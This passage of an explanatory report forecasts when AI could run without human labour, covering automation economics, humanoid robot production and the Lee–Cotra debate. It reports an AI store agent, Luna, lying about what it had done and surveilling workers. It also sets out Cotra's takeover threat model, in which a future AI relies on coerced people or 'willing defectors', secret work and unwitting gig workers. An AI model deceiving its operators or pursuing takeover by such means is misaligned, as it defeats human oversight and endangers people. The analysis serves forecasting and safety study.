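| 1% | 0.5 | 10,000-fold | 100-fold |

Binder's figure is the one in the top row for workers who can move. If they can't move, that row allows no growth, because even unlimited steel is useless without more people to install it. For any σ, letting workers move multiplies the ceiling by 1/h.

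Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Most of the studies they cite estimate how easily capital can replace labor overall and get values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for σ. They also note that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent since the dot-com boom, even as the amount of computing has grown enormously. We would expect this if more computing can't easily make up for a shortage of other things. Extra chips can't replace a failed transformer, so σ may be even lower for the work that keeps AI running, at least in the short run.

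An economy would also approach its ceiling slowly. With σ at 0.3 and 5 percent of tasks left to workers who can move between tasks, a hundredfold increase in machine work raises output 62-fold, while a thousandfold increase raises it only 72-fold.

A twentieth of the tasks does not necessarily take a twentieth of the labor, either. Jones and Tonetti assume that companies tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first. They reason that tasks that are hard for machines, such as walking and handling objects, are often easy for people. If they are right, the last twentieth of the tasks would occupy less than a twentieth of today's workers, and the ceiling would be higher than in the table.

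### Could the freed workers do the remaining jobs?

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes by default that workers can switch tasks immediately, but it also has a version in which each worker can only ever do one task. According to *GATE*, the choice usually has only a modest effect on the path of growth, presumably because machines in the model eventually take over every task, so human labor no longer limits growth. The choice would matter much more if some tasks needed people for decades. The model also doesn't distinguish between cognitive and manual work, so it can't show how hard it would be for an accountant to become a line worker.

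Location matters too, as Lee's example of the mine in Chile shows. Filling the remaining jobs at an existing mine may be easy, because the workers replaced by machines already live nearby and can change roles, as the Freeport drivers in Arizona did. But 20-fold growth would require many new mines, and people would have to move to them.

Each site also needs a minimum number of people, however little work is left. Suppose a mine employs 100 people, and machines take over 95 percent of their hours. The remaining work would occupy five people. But if the mine needs an electrician, a mechanic and a hydraulics specialist on hand day and night, it has to fill three posts for 168 hours a week. If each person works 40 hours, that takes about 13 people, who will often have nothing to do. The original 100 workers could then run about eight such mines instead of 20. Lee's objection lowers Binder's ceiling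 considerably but still allows a lot of growth.

Skill is probably a bigger obstacle than distance. A former office worker can fly to Chile in a day but can't learn to repair high-voltage equipment that quickly. Some people couldn't do the work however much they trained, because it involves heavy lifting or climbing.

High pay would persuade many people to try to enter the jobs that machines can't do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labor's share of income approaches 100 percent as machine work becomes unlimited, because human work is then the only scarce input. If workers can move into the remaining jobs, they share in the gains. If they can't, the people already in those jobs collect nearly all the income, while everyone else competes with machines that cost almost nothing. However, few people may want to train for three years for a job that a robot might take a year later. People also differ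 in which unpleasant jobs they will accept, and some would refuse certain jobs at almost any wage. Lee suggests, for example, that Taiwanese workers may be more willing than Americans to work night shifts in a chip factory.

### Cameras, earpieces and a tenfold gain

AI could shorten the training by telling people what to do as they work. Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers carrying phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, so that an AI system can watch each worker and give specific advice. The system would also use the recordings to improve how the whole factory runs, and it would coordinate large projects by tracking everyone's progress and changing the plan when someone falls behind.

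This could make it much easier to move workers between jobs. At the mine, one person with an earpiece might be able to cover for the electrician, the mechanic and the hydraulics specialist. Five people would then be enough, and the ceiling would return to 20-fold. Workers would still need practice, though. Even if an AI system tells someone which cable to cut and where to make the joint, they need steady hands and may need to be comfortable working at the top of a pole.

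To reach their tenfold estimate for this stage, Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains, which come to 12, and round the result down.

| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2-fold | The best workers in mostly manual jobs produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | 3-fold | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
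| More manual workers | 2-fold | No source given |

To achieve the first gain, AI would have to make the typical worker as productive as the "best" workers, who are three standard deviations above the average. If productivity follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 700 is that good. Davidson and Hadshar think AI might push people beyond today's best, but they offer no evidence that it can.

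The second gain may partly repeat the first, since some firms are more productive partly because they have better workers. Top firms may also have better machines, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by comparing the average firm with one two standard deviations above it, rather than three. Even so, their threefold estimate is in the upper half of the range they found.

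The third gain is the weakest. Billions of people already do physical work, so doubling their number would take billions more, and there are probably not that many office workers worldwide. Doubling is more plausible in a rich country with a large office workforce. But the new workers would also need tools and materials, because twice as many people sharing the same excavators won't dig twice as much.

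With the lowest figures for the first two gains and no extra workers, output rises only 2.7-fold. With the highest figures and twice as many workers, it rises 14-fold. Davidson and Hadshar use more cautious numbers when they estimate how fast robots could multiply. They assume a two- to fourfold speedup from better workers and firms, and reject sixfold as too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly. They also acknowledge that making people this productive might take away some of their freedom.

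Multiplying this tenfold gain by Binder's 20-fold ceiling would double-count the office workers who provide the third gain, because Binder's ceiling already includes them among the people moved into the remaining task. The first two gains could raise the ceiling, though, because each person in that task would get more done.

### AI systems that already hire people

In 2026, a few companies began letting AI systems hire people for physical work. The startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. They are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Another of the company's agents hired a barista for a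 café after screening résumés and interviewing candidates by phone.

Luna has been a poor manager in some ways. KTVU reports that it made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, adds that Luna lied about what it had done, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. This is a discouraging start if AI direction is supposed to make organizations three times as productive, though Luna is an early experiment and AI models are improving quickly.

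RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents find people and pay them for errands. Semafor reports that it has more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. But a reporter who spent two days looking for work on the site earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* suggests the site is probably a joke, although one that exposes a real gap in what AI can do. The company's description on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, mentions more serious uses, such as collecting data for robotics companies and running an AI-managed laundromat.

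Closing a car door is a small task that Waymo's driverless taxis can't yet do themselves. If a passenger leaves a door open, the car can't move until someone closes it. In Atlanta, Waymo has been testing a system that alerts nearby DoorDash delivery drivers, Euronews (2026) reports. One driver was offered around $10 to close a door, according to 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that the pay can reach $24. The job takes seconds and almost no skill, but someone has to be close by, as at Lee's mine. Waymo's long-term solution is to put automatic doors on future cars, which is much simpler than sending a humanoid.

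These cases show that AI systems can recruit people for simple physical jobs, but they are much weaker evidence for a tenfold gain, which depends on AI making people better at difficult work.

### A million people or a thousand

If machines do 99 percent of the work and people can move into the remaining 1 percent, output can rise at least 100-fold (between six and seven doublings) before there are too few workers. Automating the last 1 percent would therefore make little difference to growth until the economy was already enormous.

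Jones and Tonetti's forecasts look much less dramatic. If automation continues at its historical pace, they project growth of only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when the last human tasks disappear. They define an explosion as infinite income, though, and a 100-fold rise falls well short of that. Much of the delay comes from the time it takes to automate the earlier tasks. In the companion paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that growth accelerates once machines can do "the vast majority" of the tasks that hold it back, which allows for a few that they can't do.

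AI is self-sufficient only if machines can do every task. If everyone dies, y in the formula falls to zero and output eventually does too, whether people were doing 5 percent of the tasks or 0.01 percent.

Fast growth can keep AI dependent on many people. In Binder's example, an economy that has grown 20-fold still employs everyone it started with, because they have all moved into the one task machines still can't do. The number of people AI needs falls only if automation advances faster than AI's infrastructure grows. The table below assumes that AI starts out needing 20 million people, in line with Cotra's guess that today's AI depends on tens of millions.

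| Share of their work automated | People needed for today's AI | People needed if its infrastructure grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 million | 100 million |
| 99% | 200,000 | 20 million |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 2 million |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 99.995% | 1,000 | 100,000 |

At Lee's figure of 95 to 99 percent, AI at its present size would still depend on at least 200,000 people. Cotra asked him whether millions of robots might need only thousands of people, and he said no, because the remaining tasks are spread across too many places. Keeping one person on hand day and night at 1,000 mines, factories and power stations would take 4,200 people, even if they rarely had anything to do.

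These numbers matter to Cotra because of the risk of an AI takeover. If AI needs a million workers, it has to keep them cooperating, and many of them could strike or sabotage the equipment. It would also be hard to hide what they were working on. If AI needs only thousands or hundreds, she thinks coerced people or "willing defectors" could be enough. The work might even happen in secret, as Cotra notes it does in the scenario *AI 2027*. A site like RentAHuman could make this easier, since someone paid for one small errand may not know what it is for.

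Workers' bargaining power also depends on how easily AI could replace them with other people. A few hundred technicians who alone know how to repair a certain machine could halt chip production by refusing to work. But if AI could guide any healthy adult through the repair, it would need only a few hundred people out of billions, and one person's refusal would hardly matter. Cotra therefore suggests tracking whether the remaining workers need specialized expertise, as well as how many there are. Better AI instructions could weaken people's bargaining power long before robots can do the work.

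## How does a bet on humanoids change forecasts of AI self-sufficiency?

Forecasts of when AI could do without people altogether differ by decades. In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. By her forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing for centuries. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gave self-sufficiency less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and put his median at 50 years, or about 2076. He saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

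Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate software and physical work in parallel, as they are trying to do now, and that AI systems become much more intelligent overall. Lee's forecast assumes that replacing people requires humanoid robots. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the characteristics of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

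Scaling up production in 10 to 20 years would be quite fast. Going from a first batch of 1,000 robots to 100 million takes about 17 doublings, so Lee allows 7 to 14 months for each. Humanoid shipments are now doubling about every seven months. If production takes 10 to 20 of his 50 years, he must expect to wait roughly 30 to 40 years for a prototype with a body as good as ours.

Cotra asked Lee whether forecasters should extrapolate if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that production growth and falling costs are predictable once they start, but said that robots also have to be easy to repair. They can't settle the question by looking at today's growth, because they disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

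### Forecasts of tasks, prices and sales

Other forecasts from 2025 and 2026 cover narrower events, which are easier to check. Alongside their production study, Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. These were some of the estimates in mid-October 2026.

| Event | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Commercially available robots can build IKEA furniture on their own | November 2029 | 32 |
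| Commercially available robots can build a personal computer on their own | February 2030 | 23 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 |
| Someone launches a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031 | 60% | 21 |

These dates imply rapid progress, since Rivière and Denain gave furniture assembly the lowest of their five grades as recently as February 2026. In June, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, so the date moved six months closer in about four months. But the question has so few forecasters that a handful of new predictions could move it back.

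The questions don't mention humanoids, and Lee could accept every date without changing his own forecast. A robot that can build a house may still cost too much or break down too often to replace builders. The last few tasks may also take much longer than the rest. As of October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable general household robot in August 2032, but they didn't expect a robot that can change a diaper (Metaculus, 2024) until July 2041, almost nine years later.

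In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74 percent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45 percent in October 2025.

Sales forecasts are hard to reconcile. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Bank of America expected companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grew at a constant annual rate, they would total about 2.4 million over the five years. Yet forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected almost 3.5 million sales for household tasks alone before 2031.

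The bank's figure for 2026 already looks too high. Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). To reach the bank's figure, companies would have to ship another 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

Bank of America also expects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, which is at least three times as many as Lee has in mind and 16 years before his median date. Both forecasts could be right only if billions of humanoids still couldn't do some essential work.

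### Which robots count as progress?

Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine". If robotics advances quickly but companies build very few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that specialized machines still need people beside them. If employers can drop humanoids into a growing share of jobs, he can imagine automation reaching 100 percent after a decade or so.

Cotra would count as progress toward self-sufficiency any machine that takes over more of the work AI depends on. She thinks specialized robots might account for a lot of that progress, but she expects full automation to rely heavily on general-purpose ones. She grants that the last few percent of the work may need "fully humanoid robots or something more exotic". She and someone betting on humanoids could therefore agree about that last part and still disagree about what to watch until then.

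If carried out, Toyota's plans would be substantial progress by Cotra's measure but very little by Lee's. The company is considering about 400,000 robots for its factories from 2028, at a cost of around 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) a year. Most would be industrial machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), which cites Reuters and adds that Toyota hasn't approved a budget.

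Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*, a Turkish report that cites Nikkei Asia, describes all 400,000 robots planned for Toyota's factories as humanoids, as does Vedomosti. If they were right, Toyota alone would be planning to install 25 times as many humanoids as the world made in 2025. The one model Ekonomim describes, ELEY, has wheels and two-fingered grippers. Forecasters who use humanoid numbers as a leading indicator of AI self-sufficiency need to check whether the robots being counted are humanoid.

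What the robots do also matters. Interact Analysis, a market research firm, estimates that factories made more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, ten times as many as in 2024, but that only about 10 percent went into real-world applications. IDC similarly finds that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85 percent of deployments that year. A robot that greets theme park visitors may be a good product, but it doesn't reduce AI's need for electricians.

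A better sign for Lee's purposes would be the number of humanoids that do jobs people used to do, without a person standing by. Even that number could miss important progress, because a factory designed around machines from the start might need neither people nor humanoids.

### Skipping conventional robots

AI might also become self-sufficient without many robots like today's. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data center directing people and robots in laboratory research that eventually produces small, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. In her January essay, she suggests that AI's code might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

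Tiny machines like these would need no precision gears or car-sized factories. Some bacteria double in hours and fruit flies can double in days, so a useful machine that reproduced at anything like those rates would soon exist in huge numbers. But AI also needs something to run on, so besides copying themselves, the machines would have to build chips and power stations or do the computing themselves.

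Lee doesn't rule this out. He thinks enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight, where airplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody is close to building a mechanical bird that is as energy-efficient as a real one and can land on a branch. A human hand may be equally hard to imitate because, unlike a steel one, it heals when cut. Lee sees this as a reason robots may fall short of people for a long time. Cotra replies that AI might then use a technology closer to biology, and that this could happen before robots are good enough. Davidson and Hadshar expect the opposite order, with tiny machines arriving after automated factories approach their physical limits.

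Cotra says she and Lee disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best humans could discover radically new technology. The speed probably depends largely on experiments. A more intelligent system can choose better experiments and replace some with simulations, but cells still take time to grow. Suppose, for illustration, that human scientists would need 500 rounds of experiments, each lasting two weeks and building on the one before. They would take 19 years. If AI needed 50 rounds, it would finish in under two years. Nobody knows how many rounds such a project would take, which is why Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability.

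It would also be hard to see coming. Humanoid sales could stay flat right up to the day a laboratory succeeded.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that AI self-sufficiency has two requirements. First, AI systems must be able to run every stage of their own production, and companies must be willing to let them. Second, there must be enough machines of at least one suitable kind to do all the physical work.

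All the probabilities below are invented. The figures for the three kinds of machine assume that AI is already able and allowed to run everything.

| By the end of | AI is able and allowed to run everything | Humanoids are ready | Other robots and specialized machines are ready | Tiny self-copying machines are ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 50% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| 2046 | 70% | 35% | 45% | 15% |
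| 2056 | 80% | 55% | 65% | 25% |
| 2066 | 85% | 70% | 80% | 35% |

If only humanoids can do the job, the chance of self-sufficiency by 2046 is 0.70 × 0.35, or about 25 percent. If any of the three is enough, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.85, or about 30 percent. That leaves a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Multiplying by the 70 percent chance that AI can run everything gives 49 percent.

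The same calculation for the other years gives these results, with the median date found by drawing a straight line between the nearest two.

| What would be enough | 2036 | 2046 | 2056 | 2066 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids only | 5% | 25% | 44% | 60% | 2060 |
| Humanoids or tiny machines, independent | 7% | 31% | 53% | 68% | 2055 |
| Any of the three, independent | 16% | 49% | 71% | 82% | 2047 |
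| Any of the three, fully dependent | 10% | 32% | 52% | 68% | 2055 |

Dropping the requirement for humanoids makes the median forecast for AI self-sufficiency up to 13 years earlier. Cotra's concession about the last stretch therefore matters a lot to the forecast. If other robots and specialized machines can never fully replace human physical labor, and AI has to wait for humanoids or tiny machines, the median is eight years later, in 2055 instead of 2047.

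The 2047 date is probably too early because the three routes aren't independent. Humanoids and wheeled robots need many of the same motors, gears and batteries, and companies can often adapt one control model to both. If nobody can make a hand that lasts, both kinds of robot may be unable to do the repairs. Tiny machines need fewer of those parts, but AI might need capable robots to run the laboratories that develop these machines.

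In the fully dependent case, humanoids and tiny machines succeed only if the other robots and machines do too. Three routes are then no better than the easiest one alone, and the median is 2055. That is still earlier than 2060 only because, in the invented figures, the other robots are easier to get right than humanoids. If both were equally hard, the extra routes would make no difference.

Success with one approach to robotics can also slow another. Cheap specialized machines with human helpers would make humanoids less likely to be ready by a given date, even though robotics as a whole was doing well.

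Cotra's forecast requires fast progress in both AI and machines, so robot shape explains only part of her disagreement with Lee. In this example, there is only a 50 percent chance that AI could run everything by 2036, so no choice of machines could raise the chance of self-sufficiency by then above 50 percent. Even if we raised the figure for AI to 80 percent, the chance that at least one kind of machine is ready would have to be 63 percent to reach Cotra's better-than-even odds.

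Lee's figure of less than 10 percent by 2046 implies that humanoids have less than a 14 percent chance of being ready by then, if we keep the example's 70 percent for AI. If he accepted another, independent route that was just as likely to work, his total would still be below 19 percent. To reach Cotra's forecast, he would have to change his mind about how fast the machines will improve.

### What would change their minds

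The debate's moderator asked both of them what signs they would watch for over the next two or three years. Cotra answered only for conventional robots because she found it hard to name signs for the route through tiny machines.

| What to watch | How it would change their forecasts | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoids | Rapid growth, even in mediocre ones, would suggest to Lee that he is wrong; Cotra would track it too | More than 38,000 shipped in nine months, compared with about 16,000 made in 2025 |
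| Cost and ease of repair | Faster progress than Lee expects would shorten his timeline | Prices are falling faster than production costs; companies publish little about repairs |
| Robot hands | Cotra wants to know why they aren't better, and how fast they are improving | More sensors and joints, but still doubts about durability |
| General-purpose control | Stagnation would lengthen Cotra's timeline | Clear improvement, though often not enough for unattended work |
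| Automation of AI's supply chain | Little progress of any kind would suggest to Cotra that things are going slowly | Progress at some stages, but no measure of the whole |

The number of humanoids is growing about as fast as Lee could reasonably have meant by a takeoff in his test. But he was imagining cheap, reliable robots that could do most tasks despite poor hands, and most of today's humanoids don't do that kind of work. Counterpoint Research estimated that warehousing and logistics accounted for only 5 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. It had earlier projected that they would reach 33 percent of installations by 2027, according to the Bank of America report cited by Fortune.

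In the third quarter, most of the growth came from shops, parks and other public places. Factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids were useful, according to IT之家, and Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. Some signs of that growth have already appeared. UBTECH, a Chinese maker, has raised its 2026 shipment target for its industrial Walker S robots to 5,000, and Galbot's pharmacy robots have moved from a trial to daily operation.

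AgiBot's robots took about four months to go live at their first factory workstation, but only one to two weeks at each copy of it, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). This is encouraging for factories that repeat the same station many times. It is weaker evidence about repair work, where almost every job would be as new to the robots as that first workstation.

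AgiBot also expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. Counterpoint credits it with only about 4,600 humanoids in the third quarter, so it will probably miss that target unless it counts machines that Counterpoint leaves out.

Professional forecasters are divided too. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, one calls humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive and poor at perceiving and handling things, while another expects them to affect these jobs in the near term. Rivière, also a professional forecaster, points out that replacing seven million workers would take many robots, however capable.

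Cotra's tests are harder to apply. She asks whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, companies may not have built one because they had no profitable use for it, and better control software could create the demand. If no amount of money would buy a good hand today, the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, and her timeline for robots should be longer. No public project seems to have answered the question.

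She cited a 2025 advance by Google DeepMind, whose robots coped with small changes in their surroundings, and said that she would lengthen her timeline if control software made no further progress. The software has since improved enough for robots to use keys, wash pans and tidy unfamiliar homes, although they still fail often.

Cotra would also track how many people AI depends on, but the starting guess of "tens of millions" is so loose that the number could fall by half without anyone noticing.
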